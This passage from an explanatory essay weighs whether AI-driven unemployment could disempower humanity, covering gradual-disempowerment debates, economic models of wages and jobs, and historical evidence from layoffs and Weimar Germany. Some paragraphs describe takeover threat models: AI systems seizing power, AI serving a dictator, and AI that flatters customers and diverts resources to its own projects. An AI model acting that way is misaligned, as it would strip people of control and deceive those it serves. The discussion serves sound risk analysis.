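Grace's argument depends on AI agents having the wrong goals, so it doesn't apply to machines that take people's jobs but remain obedient. Grace also moves quickly from ability to influence. Retired people do no paid work, and many would lose a debate to a professional lobbyist, but politicians compete for their votes, which the law gives them regardless of skill. It is harder to say whether people would keep that legal power in a world run by more capable agents. Grace's answer is that they would keep only as much as those agents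 chose to give them.

If unemployment is dangerous because people lose power, replacing their wages solves only part of the problem. jesswhittles points out that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, gives people money to live on in the present system but leaves open how they would have power without jobs. A person with a generous payment could live well and still have no way to resist if the government cut it.

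The post suggests asking which jobs humans should keep for the sake of humanity as a whole, perhaps in politics or infrastructure. This is a different aim from helping the people who lose their jobs, for example by retraining clerks. Keeping people in charge of a power grid would help protect everyone's ability to change course.

Others would rather change who gains from automation. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson's warning that workers replaced by machines "lose economic and political bargaining power", and asks why critics don't instead question the economic model that concentrates wealth.

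### Several crises at once

Job loss might also contribute to a catastrophe that it couldn't cause alone. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the Oxford philosopher Bales (2025) considers what could happen if unemployment coincided with cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents, new weapons and growing inequality, all made worse by AI. Bales argues that together these problems could do much more damage than the sum of their separate effects, because some of them weaken society's ability to deal with the rest.

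Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest that weakens governments, and there is some evidence for this from earlier economic slumps. Repeated emergencies could use up money and attention, much as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people with private hospitals and gated communities might notice less of the damage and have less reason to stop it. Disinformation could make it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

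Bales sees three ways this could become an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or countries could gain lasting control. Competition could lead the most powerful groups to hand over nearly all their decisions to AI systems that pursue narrow targets, such as economic output, at the expense of human welfare. Or AI systems could seize power.

A takeover would be easier after either of the other two developments. An AI system that works for a dictator or a monopoly already has great power and can gain much more by attacking just one other powerful actor. Bales mentions a theory that the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because power there was more concentrated. A divided and exhausted society would also be slower to recognise the danger. This matters for Carlsmith's estimate of a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead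 to the disempowerment of nearly everyone, because that figure depends partly on how well people can respond.

Bales gives no probability and says he only wants to show that the scenario deserves study. He leaves out most of the good AI might do, such as improving computer security, because he is interested in the worst cases. He also notes that harms can sometimes offset each other. For example, a dramatic accident might persuade governments to regulate AI more carefully.

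### Would some work remain?

All these arguments assume that AI takes over most paid work, and many people doubt that it will. The optimists described in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) expect workers to do their present jobs with AI's help. They also expect retraining to keep job losses tolerable, as they believe it did after the industrial revolutions. A commenter on jesswhittles's post argues that human abilities have no fixed limit. Nobody could read 10,000 years ago or program a computer 500 years ago, and people using AI may learn to do things we can't yet imagine.

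Economists have another reason to expect some work to remain, called comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 100 contracts or design ten gardens, while a person can draft one contract or design one garden. The AI is better at both, but its owner gives up ten contracts for each garden it designs, while the person gives up only one. As long as computing power is limited, the owner does better by paying the person to design gardens.

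But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that the person can live on the pay. Drago and Laine report the researcher Matthew Barnett's argument that wages could fall below the cost of staying alive. If the number of AI workers grew much faster than the supply of machinery and land, an extra hour of anyone's labour would be worth less. AI systems could also keep working for less than a human needs to buy food. Estimating how far wages would fall requires economic models.

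Drago and Laine also consider jobs that people may always want humans to do, such as teaching. They argue that even if parents prefer human teachers, somebody has to pay for the schools, and governments would no longer have an economic reason to. This argument seems too strong for a democracy in which parents vote.

### Votes, property and redistribution

People without jobs would still be able to vote. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on the legal status of AI agents, says that humans will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can direct money to people whose jobs disappear.

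*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which this protection fails because robots have become legal persons and human voters are a minority. But human lawmakers would first have to give robots the vote, so the scenario assumes much of the loss of control it is meant to illustrate.

Duvenaud worries that people would keep their votes but that voting would change very little. He expects politicians to promise to protect jobs but find no workable way to slow automation. He also thinks a state could tolerate today's level of protest only while most people had jobs, because any government would feel forced to restrict people's freedom if 30% or 40% of the population had time to block roads all day.

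Wiblin pointed out that these people would be losing their political power just when they had more time and ability to use it. Duvenaud agreed, and said that their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown. He may be right, but a government facing that many angry voters could also give them what they want.

Owning property might also protect people. Tom Davidson argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. AI systems could invest the money for them. Even if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages at more than 50% and give the proceeds to people.

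Kulveit and colleagues cite the researcher Beren Millidge's point that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite a strong starting position. Duvenaud adds that English kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Both examples show that ownership can fail to preserve power in a fast-changing economy, but the winners were other people. The kings also lost their power amid open conflict. Parliament fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled the country when his opponents rose against him.

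Duvenaud admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't go on collecting a small share of the machines' output forever. He argues more convincingly that they would be very vulnerable. A worker who loses all their savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments couldn't replace that income if it stopped.

Many people own little or no capital, so they would depend on redistribution if they lost their jobs. Chin describes a path to gradual loss of control in which AI displaces people from viable jobs and they can no longer afford basic necessities. Adequate payments would block this path by covering those necessities. The payments might also be cheap. If the machine economy were hundreds of times larger than today's economy, a very small share of it would support everyone.

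Duvenaud worries that if everyone lived on such payments from a fixed fund, every extra payment to one group would leave less for the others. People who live by producing things can succeed without hurting anyone else. He accepts that this problem is smaller if people can persuade the government to enlarge the fund. He also worries that governments might have to decide whose way of life deserves support. Drago and Laine add that a country paying a generous income out of AI taxes could fall behind rivals that didn't.

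*Token Taxes* argues for taxing AI while governments still have a reason to care about workers. Norway's history supports acting early, though the paper's description of Oman is doubtful.

### Would the owners lose power too?

Davidson grants that these pressures could leave a small number of business owners and officials in control of everyone else, but he doubts that this small group would lose power too. If AI systems are obedient and truthful, they can warn the leaders of the United States, China and the main AI companies that they are about to lose power because of competition. Only a few dozen people would need to cooperate, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. He guesses that a world in which AI obeys people but everyone loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

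Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to limit what leaders can do, because those who insist on human control will lose to those who don't. A president could still sign every document while AI systems wrote the options, drafted the laws and judged the results. A president who could no longer understand or reverse the decisions would have lost control. Davidson replies that handing decisions to a competent AI that shares your aims may serve you better than making them yourself. The two sides disagree partly about what power is. Davidson thinks it is enough for people to get what they would have wanted, while Kulveit and colleagues also want people to be able to direct what happens.

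Davidson describes a version of universal disempowerment that he finds more convincing than he expected. In it, hundreds of companies sell competing AI products, and customers prefer the ones that flatter them and play down distant dangers. People come to see nothing wrong with letting AI systems spend resources on the systems' own projects, and they treat warnings as attacks on their way of life. The scenario requires AI that is somewhat misaligned but doesn't seek power. Davidson thinks this condition may not last, because people would put millions of AI systems to work on fixing the misalignment.

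He also argues that a gradual danger leaves time to respond, so much of the work can wait until people understand the danger better. That depends on people noticing it while they can still act. Unemployment figures may not be enough, because people could lose influence while still employed, or keep it after losing their jobs. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of economic output, separately from the shares of labour and capital, and the proportion of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

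## What economic models say about job loss

Whether people could lose power along with their jobs depends on how much work AI takes over, how quickly, and what happens to pay. Economists study these questions with models, sets of equations that turn assumptions about AI into figures for output, wages and unemployment. They can use a model to find out which assumptions matter most, but they need other evidence to judge whether those assumptions are right.

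*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the US economy up to the start of 2030. It describes a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario and gives no probability for any of them. Anthropic, which sells the kind of AI the paper is about, published it through its research institute in September 2026, though the paper states that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

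### From an automated task to a lost job

The paper uses a task-based model, which divides production into tasks done by either workers or machines. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives the example of a nurse. AI can help her draft discharge instructions, which economists call augmentation. It can also order the ward's supplies without her, which is automation, but it can't bathe a patient. It may also create new tasks for her, such as checking how well an AI system sorts incoming patients.

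Korinek and colleagues divide workers into two groups. AI directly affects only the first, cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62.4% of US workers. The second group includes electricians, builders and drivers.

When AI automates cognitive tasks, firms want fewer cognitive workers at the current wage. They would keep everyone if pay dropped far enough at once, but pay adjusts slowly. The model assumes that it takes a year to close half the gap between actual pay and the pay that would keep everyone employed. In the meantime, firms stop replacing people who quit, and they lay off workers if that doesn't reduce their staff enough.

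Demand for other work rises at the same time. If AI speeds up building design and permits, for example, there may be more construction projects and more jobs for builders. But a software engineer can't quickly become an electrician. In normal times, only about one in seven unemployed people who find work switch groups. To match this, the model assumes that searching for a job in the other group is 17% as effective as searching in one's own.

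The modest scenario keeps that figure, while the substantial and extreme scenarios lower it to 8% and 4%, partly because managers and professionals switch less often than sales and office workers, and partly because many people would be looking for the same jobs at once. Nobody can estimate these figures precisely, because AI has not yet displaced enough people.

The scenarios also differ in how much AI replaces workers instead of helping them. Automation makes up 50% of AI use in the modest scenario, 75% in the substantial one and 90% in the extreme one. In the modest scenario, one new human task appears for every two that AI automates, which is roughly the ratio of new to automated tasks in the United States between 1987 and 2017. In the substantial scenario, one appears for every four, and in the extreme scenario, none appear.

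### The three scenarios in numbers

Three quantities determine how much AI raises productivity. The first, *m*, is the share of the economy's work that AI can affect. The second, *d*, is the share of that work in which people or firms use it. The third, *a*, is the productivity gain on a task when they use it, measured as a natural logarithm. A value of 0.30 means that productivity on the task rises by 35%, and 0.80 means that it more than doubles.

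| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can affect (*m*) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Share of it done with AI (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Log gain per use (*a*) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Share of all work done with AI (*m* × *d*) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Share of cognitive work done with AI | 6% | 19% | 48% |
| Productivity gain in log points (100 × 0.6 × *m* × *d* × *a*) | 0.7 | 3.2 | 14.4 |
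| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |

In the extreme scenario, AI does or assists with 30% of all work (0.5 × 0.6). All of this is cognitive work, which makes up 62.4% of all work, so AI is involved in 48% of cognitive work (0.30 ÷ 0.624).

The productivity formula multiplies the share of work done with AI by the gain per use, then by 0.6, because workers' pay accounts for about 60% of the cost of production. The result is in log points, which are close to percentages when small. The extreme scenario's 14.4 log points equal about 15.5%. The formula is an approximation that overstates large gains, and the full model gives 13.4%.

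GDP rises by more than productivity because AI makes capital more profitable, so investors build more of it. By 2030 the extreme scenario has 56% more capital, such as machines and data centres, than it would have without AI. Higher productivity adds roughly 13 log points to GDP and the extra capital adds about 21, while lower employment subtracts about 5. The total of about 29 is close to the 28 log points that correspond to a 32% rise in GDP.

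The scenarios differ even more in what happens to workers.

| At the start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
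| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed, compared with about one in eight workers across the economy. The economy-wide rate is lower because unemployment falls in other occupations, where workers have become scarce. Out of every 100 people in the labour force, about 13 fewer have cognitive jobs than before, about five more have other jobs, and about eight more are unemployed.

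An economy-wide unemployment rate of 11.9% would be higher than the annual peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis, even though the economy would be growing by 15% a year.

In the extreme scenario, workers' total income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, because their share of income falls from about 60% to 45% but the economy is 32% larger. Owners of capital receive all of the extra output, and their income is 81% higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly the cost of Social Security and Medicare combined, would restore cognitive workers' lost income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. The model can't be used to predict whether a government would make these transfers.

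Almost all of the difference between the three scenarios appears after 2027, so the small effects on the labour market so far are compatible with any of them.

### Lower pay or fewer jobs

The unemployment figures depend heavily on how quickly pay adjusts. If cognitive wages in the extreme scenario could fall immediately, 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed, but cognitive pay would be 42% lower than without AI. If wages adjusted very slowly, taking about seven years to close half the gap to their new level, pay would be 2.8% higher than without AI and 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. Unemployment could therefore be low even when workers have lost much of their income. The rate also wouldn't count people who had stopped looking for work, and the model leaves them out by assuming that everyone who loses a job keeps searching.

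Pay also depends on how readily investors supply new capital. The main results assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting capital. If it grew by only 1%, machines would stay scarce and expensive, and their owners would take more of the gains. The average wage in the extreme scenario would then be 9.2% lower than without AI, instead of 9.7% higher.

Workers can do especially badly, and the economy can gain little, when AI is only slightly better than they are. If a firm replaces a $100 task with a machine that costs $95, the worker loses $100 of pay and the economy saves $5. Economists call this "so-so" automation. Korinek and colleagues tested a version of the substantial scenario with more automation, no new tasks, slower re-employment and scarce capital. GDP rose by 7.2%, but compensating cognitive workers would have used up 84% of the gain.

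### What the model leaves out

Korinek and colleagues say they exclude financial crises, ordinary recessions, politics and catastrophic risks. They also leave out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason they stop at 2030. The robotics omission matters for the 33.6% rise in non-cognitive wages, because capable robots would compete for the jobs that displaced office workers are supposed to move into.

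AI also speeds up research only slightly in the model. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas is just 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Physical experiments slow research down in the model, and new discoveries don't lead to better AI. The paper calls its estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound", and at least two economists who reviewed a draft thought it might be too low.

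According to Anthropic, some reviewers also doubted that occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all. Some thought the extreme scenario worked better as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest scenario understated what the data already show.

The model's most important omission for unemployment is consumer demand. It doesn't account for jobs lost because people who have lost their income spend less.

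### When customers lose their jobs

A laid-off analyst stops eating out, so a restaurant cuts its waiters' hours, and the waiters then buy less from other businesses. Suppose people cut their spending by 50 cents for every dollar of income they lose. An initial income loss of $100 billion then leads to further losses of $50 billion, $25 billion and so on, for a total of $200 billion. In the extreme scenario, this fall in spending would deepen job loss because it would reduce jobs in the occupations that displaced workers are supposed to move into.

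*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that competition would stop firms from holding back on automation even if they could foresee the lost sales. Suppose a firm replaces a worker who costs $100 with an AI system that does the same work for $30. The worker gets back $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If ten similar firms share that loss, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 in sales, while saving $70 in costs.

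Each further task is harder to automate than the last. Each of the ten firms gains by automating until the difficulty of the next task adds $66.50 to its cost, so they all continue to that point. If they acted together to maximise their joint profits, they would stop at $35. They therefore automate almost twice as much as is good for them, but a firm that holds back alone loses profit. A monopolist would stop at the right point because it would bear the whole loss in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on automation equal to the loss that each firm imposes on the others.

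This explains why foresight might not prevent excessive automation, but it doesn't show that the economy would collapse. In the basic version of the model, firms decide only once, so there is no second round of layoffs, and the industry makes as many goods as before and sells them at a lower price. The basic version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that excessive automation persists when they relax this assumption.

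A more dramatic version of the idea reached investors in February 2026, when Citrini Research and Alap Shah published a long, speculative essay, as Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* (2026) describes it. The essay is a fictional account of June 2028, in which layoffs and falling demand feed each other with "no natural brake". Its invented figures, which are not forecasts, include 10.2% unemployment and a 38% fall in the S&P 500 share index, according to IBTimes UK's *Ken Griffin's Citadel Securities Debunks Citrini's Terrifying 2028 AI Doomsday Prediction*.

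The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that cheaper production has historically made people richer. According to Fortune (2026), the firm argued that lower prices let consumers buy more and higher profits lead to more investment. A blog post, *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, adds the accounting objection that GDP can't rise while every kind of spending falls. It argues that income going to owners of capital doesn't disappear, since technology companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres.

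The accounting objection is correct that output can't boom without buyers, but output and spending can still fall together in a recession. In the extreme scenario, workers as a group can buy about as much as they could have without AI, so firms can sell the extra output only if owners of capital spend or invest nearly all of the extra income. If owners try to save it and too few people want to borrow and invest, demand will fall short. If owners invest it, the economy can boom while building data centres instead of the things unemployed people need.

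Governments and central banks could also respond. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic policies for AI*, agree that AI could cause a slump by moving income away from workers, who spend more of what they earn. They find that a central bank could turn the slump into a boom by making borrowing cheaper. But this could worsen inflation in the short run, and interest rates might later be too close to zero to cut further. Fornaro and Wolf also suggest subsidising employment and cutting taxes on labour, which would support workers' incomes and make them cheaper to hire. An unchecked spiral is therefore unlikely unless these policies also fail or come too late.

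### Why Acemoglu expects so little

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to have a much smaller effect. *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025) uses a version of the same productivity formula, Hulten's theorem, which estimates the gain for the whole economy from the share of tasks AI affects and the average saving on each. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate that AI will raise US GDP by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, with productivity growing by about 0.05% a year.

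The modest scenario reaches a similar rise in GDP by 2030. The gap between Acemoglu's estimate and the extreme scenario therefore comes mostly from the formula's inputs. Doubling each of three inputs (the share of work AI can affect, the share done with AI and the gain per use) would make the productivity gain eight times as large.

Acemoglu drew partly on a 2023 study that found AI might affect about 20% of US job tasks. No AI agent could finish a day's worth of software work then, so the share is probably higher now. But firms may be slow to use AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, people and firms used AI for only about 10% of the work it could affect. If that figure rises slowly, the economic effect by 2030 could be small even if AI has become very capable.

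Acemoglu's method is also limited because it adds up savings on particular tasks. Even with better data, it would be of little use for studying an economy in which people have no other tasks to move to.

### If machines could do all the work

Korinek and Suh (2024) study that possibility in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine would need to do them, and assume that machines take over harder and harder tasks as computing power grows.

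Automation affects wages in two opposite ways. Most products need many different tasks, so cheaper machine work makes the remaining human work more valuable. For example, a builder's work is worth more when designs and materials are plentiful. But automation also pushes people into the tasks that remain. If the range of tasks machines can do grows faster than investors build machines, there are too many workers for the remaining tasks, and some have to do work that machines can also do. Competition then pulls everyone's pay down to what it costs to use a machine for the same work.

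The outcome depends on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Suppose the supply of harder tasks is endless, and machines take over a fixed percentage of the remaining human tasks each year. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, their equations give the following long-run results.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% | Grow by 2% a year |
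| 9% | Grow by 18% a year |
| 15% | Grow by 6% a year |
| More than 18% | Collapse and then stagnate |

The percentages depend on the chosen values, but the pattern holds more generally. Faster automation helps workers up to a point, beyond which the benefit shrinks and wages eventually collapse.

If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse no matter how much people invest. In a simulation where machines take 20 years to reach that limit, wages rise slightly at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. When it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. The economy then grows by 18% a year, but a worker earns almost two-thirds less than at the start.

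The collapse can also be temporary. In another simulation, AI quickly automates a large share of tasks but leaves many that are hard to automate. Wages collapse, then start to recover around the ninth year, once there is enough capital to make workers scarce again. Society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs, such as those of priests and judges, for people. Scarce land or minerals would make the outlook worse by limiting how many useful machines investors can build.

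Wages collapse in these cases but employment does not, because everyone in the basic model keeps working at whatever wage the market offers. Unemployment would appear if the wage fell below the legal minimum or below what people were willing to accept. The model also has a single representative household that owns all the capital, so it can make up for lost wages with income from that capital, whereas real people who own no capital could not.

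Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about pay. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Producing energy or food is bottleneck work, while live performance and hospitality are supplementary. In his model, AI eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it, and some supplementary work may remain entirely human.

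People can still earn money after that because computing power is limited and has other uses. But in the long run, nobody can earn more than it would cost to replace them. If replacing an accountant for an hour takes $20 worth of computing power, the accountant's hourly pay can't stay above $20. Wages stop keeping up with growth, and the labour share falls toward zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains would add a negligible 10²⁸.

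Restrepo nevertheless argues that workers' total pay would be at least as high as before AGI, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. They would stay outside the zone only if they earned at least as much there. The argument covers workers as a group, so those in particular occupations could still earn less. It also assumes that the zone would not have to compete with AI companies for land, energy or minerals.

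This is compatible with the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's paper because the two papers have different starting points. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no computing power. Korinek and Suh start with machines already doing about 61% of tasks, which makes the remaining human work more valuable. In their basic equations, the wage after full automation equals what it would be if machines had never existed. That wage satisfies Restrepo's minimum but would be a disaster for someone used to present-day pay.

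Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) raise a similar objection in *Discussion*, their reply to Restrepo. They consider the benefit to workers "much less assured" because it is unclear whether going from today's partial automation to full automation would help them. They also expect the change to be slow in some fields, citing a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. The study estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades in many cases, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

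How sudden the losses would be also depends on what limits automation. In Restrepo's model, if computing power is scarce, wages change gradually and workers have time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful but a task still needs a better algorithm, firms can automate the task as soon as someone finds one. Employment in that task then drops at once, and workers whose last remaining task has been automated take a sudden pay cut.

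Restrepo assumes throughout that workers receive the market value of what they produce. Thompson and colleagues warn that the owners of AI systems could become rich enough to gain overwhelming political power and change how income is shared. In that case, neither the wages in these models nor the transfers that could make up for lost wages would be secure.

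## What earlier mass unemployment did

Economic models can estimate how many people AI might put out of work, but not the effects on their health or their countries' politics. Earlier slumps and mass layoffs provide some evidence on both. Losing a job can raise a person's risk of dying, but the resulting deaths are far too few to count as a global catastrophe. The political effects can be much worse. The Great Depression helped bring the Nazis to power in Germany, and the war they started killed tens of millions of people.

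### Deaths after a layoff

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) compared men in Pennsylvania who lost long-held jobs during the 1980s with similar men who were not displaced. It matched the earnings records of a 5% sample of the state's workers to federal death records up to 2006. All the men had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. A man counted as displaced if he left his firm between 1980 and 1986 and its workforce had shrunk by at least 30% from its peak.

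In the years just after the layoff, the displaced men's death rate was 50% to 100% higher than expected. The gap then narrowed, but 20 years later their death rate was still 10% to 15% higher than expected. If the gap never closed, a man who lost his job at 40 would lose 12 to 18 months of life. Men who lost their jobs near retirement age suffered little long-term effect, perhaps because they could soon draw a pension and get public health insurance.

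Firms might have laid off their sickest workers, which would make job loss look deadlier than it is. To check this, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including those who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. The results were similar. Lower pay probably explains much of the lasting harm, since the displaced men still earned about 15% less than expected after 11 years.

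The percentages are large partly because few men of that age die in any given year. Between 1987 and 1993, about 5.2 of every 1,000 displaced men died each year, compared with 3.7 per 1,000 other men. The same gap among 10 million displaced workers would mean about 15,000 extra deaths a year. That is a serious harm, but much smaller than Bostrom and Cirkovic's example of a global catastrophe, a pandemic that kills 10 million people.

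The effect may also be smaller elsewhere, because Pennsylvania was in a severe recession and the study covers only men who had held stable jobs. Sullivan and von Wachter cite a Swedish study that found extra deaths among men for up to four years after workplaces closed, but a Finnish study found none. Europeans often have health insurance whether or not they work, and they typically lose less pay after a layoff.

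Suicide rises with unemployment in Europe too. *Exploration of Influence of Socioeconomic Determinants on Mortality in the European Union* summarises a study by David Stuckler and colleagues. For each one-point rise in the unemployment rate, suicides among people under 65 rose by 0.79%, homicides rose by 0.79%, and road deaths fell by 1.39%. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises US unemployment by about eight points. At the European rate, that would mean about 6% more suicides among people under 65. The increase could be larger, because Stuckler and colleagues found a greater effect when unemployment rose by more than three points.

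Government help may weaken this link. *The Impact of Economic Recessions on Depression, Anxiety, and Trauma-Related Disorders* summarises a later study of 24 European countries, which found that male suicides rose by 0.94% for each one-point rise in male unemployment. Every extra $10 per person that governments spent on helping people back to work lowered that increase by 0.026 points, so an extra $100 would lower it to about 0.68%. But countries that spend more on such programmes also differ in other ways, which may explain the weaker link.

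### Why life expectancy rose in the Depression

US unemployment reached 23% during the Great Depression, according to Scientific American's *When the Economy Is in the Red*. Yet life expectancy rose from about 57 years in 1929 to 63 in 1933, as Little reports for History.com. Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009) found in *Life and death during the Great Depression* that death rates fell at almost every age. Suicides rose, but they made up less than 2% of deaths. Between 1920 and 1940, death rates for most age groups tended to peak during strong economic growth.

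Life expectancy had been rising for decades before the Depression, so its rise in the 1930s doesn't mean that the Depression saved lives. *Race and life expectancy in the United States in the Great Depression* (Bruckner, Ima and colleagues, 2018) used the trend from 1900 to 1929 to project a plausible range for the 1930s. Life expectancy for the whole population stayed within that range, but for nonwhite Americans it rose above it. This may be because fewer Black people were moving out of the South, though the study couldn't test that explanation.

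*Great depression did not significantly improve life expectancy in the USA*, a summary from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, describes another study by Stuckler and colleagues, which covered 114 US cities and 36 states. Higher rates of bank closures were associated with more suicides but fewer deaths in car accidents. The researchers want further work on whether Prohibition and the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's relief and recovery programme, protected people's health.

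The pattern after the 2008 financial crisis was similar. In Spain, death rates in almost every social group fell faster from 2008 to 2011 than in the previous four years, according to research reviewed in *Business cycle and mortality in Spain*. *The financial crisis, health and health inequities in Europe* reports that suicides in Greece rose by 17% between 2007 and 2010. Both are comparisons over time, so other changes in those years could have contributed.

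Job loss can shorten the lives of displaced workers even while the national death rate falls. Sullivan and von Wachter point out that most workers keep their jobs in a recession. Those who do may have more free time without losing much lifetime income, while displaced workers can lose income for decades. AI might cause the same harm to displaced workers without the benefits of a recession. In the extreme scenario, the economy booms while unemployment rises, so there would be no particular reason to expect fewer accidents on the roads or at work.

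### Who turned to the Nazis

Between 1928 and 1932, the number of unemployed Germans rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million, and the Nazi share of the vote rose from under 3% to 37%. Some of the unemployed voted for the Nazis, but *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) found that as a group they supported the party less than the average voter did. They were more likely to turn to the Communists or, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats.

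The Nazis did best among a group that King and colleagues call the working poor, which included shopkeepers, small farmers and other self-employed people, domestic workers, and people who helped in a relative's business. The slump cut their incomes but was unlikely to leave them unemployed. They had little to gain from the Communists' welfare policies, and the Nazis promised to protect private property and help small businesses. But in many Catholic areas, domestic workers stayed loyal to the Centre Party, which had the Church's support and links to local welfare programmes.

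These findings are estimates because the ballot was secret. Records for 681 areas list how many people had each type of job and how many voted for each party, but not how each person voted. If an area had 635 Nazi voters and 247 domestic workers, anywhere from zero to 247 of the domestic workers could have voted Nazi. King and colleagues used a statistical model to narrow such ranges.

Some of the results are hard to take literally. The model implies that nearly all self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932. It suggests that self-employed people in Catholic areas with high unemployment strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, which King and colleagues can't explain. King and colleagues also had to use occupation data from the 1933 census for all the earlier elections. The broad contrast between the unemployed and the self-employed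 is more credible than the exact percentages, and other historians have also found that the unemployed favoured the Communists.

Mass unemployment can still be politically harmful. A shopkeeper whose customers have lost their jobs also loses income, and may blame the government. If AI has similar effects, the most dangerous reaction might come from people who still have work but earn much less than before.

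### Spending cuts and a failed bank

The German government made the slump harder to bear. Heinrich Brüning, chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, raised taxes and cut spending by emergency decree. Adjusted for inflation, central government spending fell by 14% and state spending by 8% between 1930 and 1932. King and colleagues note that the government also dismantled unemployment insurance, which had existed only since 1927.

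*Austerity and the Rise of the Nazi Party* (Galofré-Vilà, Meissner and colleagues, 2021) examined whether places with more austerity, meaning spending cuts and tax rises, swung further toward the Nazis. It covered about 100 cities and 1,000 districts over four elections from 1930 to 1933. An increase in austerity of one standard deviation, a measure of how much values typically vary, was associated with a rise of a quarter to a half of a standard deviation in the Nazi vote. The link was especially strong for cuts to health and welfare. Local unemployment had no clear link to the Nazi vote in most of the city estimates.

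A severe local slump could have caused both deeper cuts and more Nazi votes. To reduce this problem, Galofré-Vilà and colleagues also compared neighbouring districts on opposite sides of state borders, which had similar economies but different state budgets. The Nazis still did better where austerity was harsher. This is fairly good evidence that austerity mattered, although neighbouring districts could have differed in ways the data don't record. The method is less useful for explaining the national surge, because comparing districts can't reveal the effect of anything that influenced them all equally.

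Brüning's successor, Franz von Papen, began to relax austerity in the second half of 1932, and the Nazi vote fell from 37.3% in July to 33.1% in November. The timing fits the theory, but the economy was also starting to recover, and an international conference had just suspended Germany's war debts.

The collapse of a large bank had a similar effect. In *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization*, Doerr, Gissler and colleagues studied the 1931 banking crisis, which centred on Danatbank's failure. They compared cities whose firms relied on Danatbank with less exposed cities that had been similar before the crisis. Average city incomes fell by 14 percentage points during the crisis, and the exposed cities lost a further six to eight. Exposure increased the Nazis' gains between September 1930 and July 1932 by as much as 2.5 points. The party gained 19 points nationally in that period, so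 the failure of one bank can explain only a small part of its rise.

The effect also depended on whom people blamed. The Nazis gained few extra votes in cities exposed to the failure of Dresdner Bank, which their propaganda had not attacked, according to *Financial Crises and Political Radicalization* (2022). The crisis increased Nazi support more in cities with a history of antisemitism. After Hitler took power, attacks on Jews and deportations were more frequent where the crisis had hit harder. Economic distress seems to have been most dangerous where a party could blame it on a group that many people already hated.

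### Countries that stayed democratic

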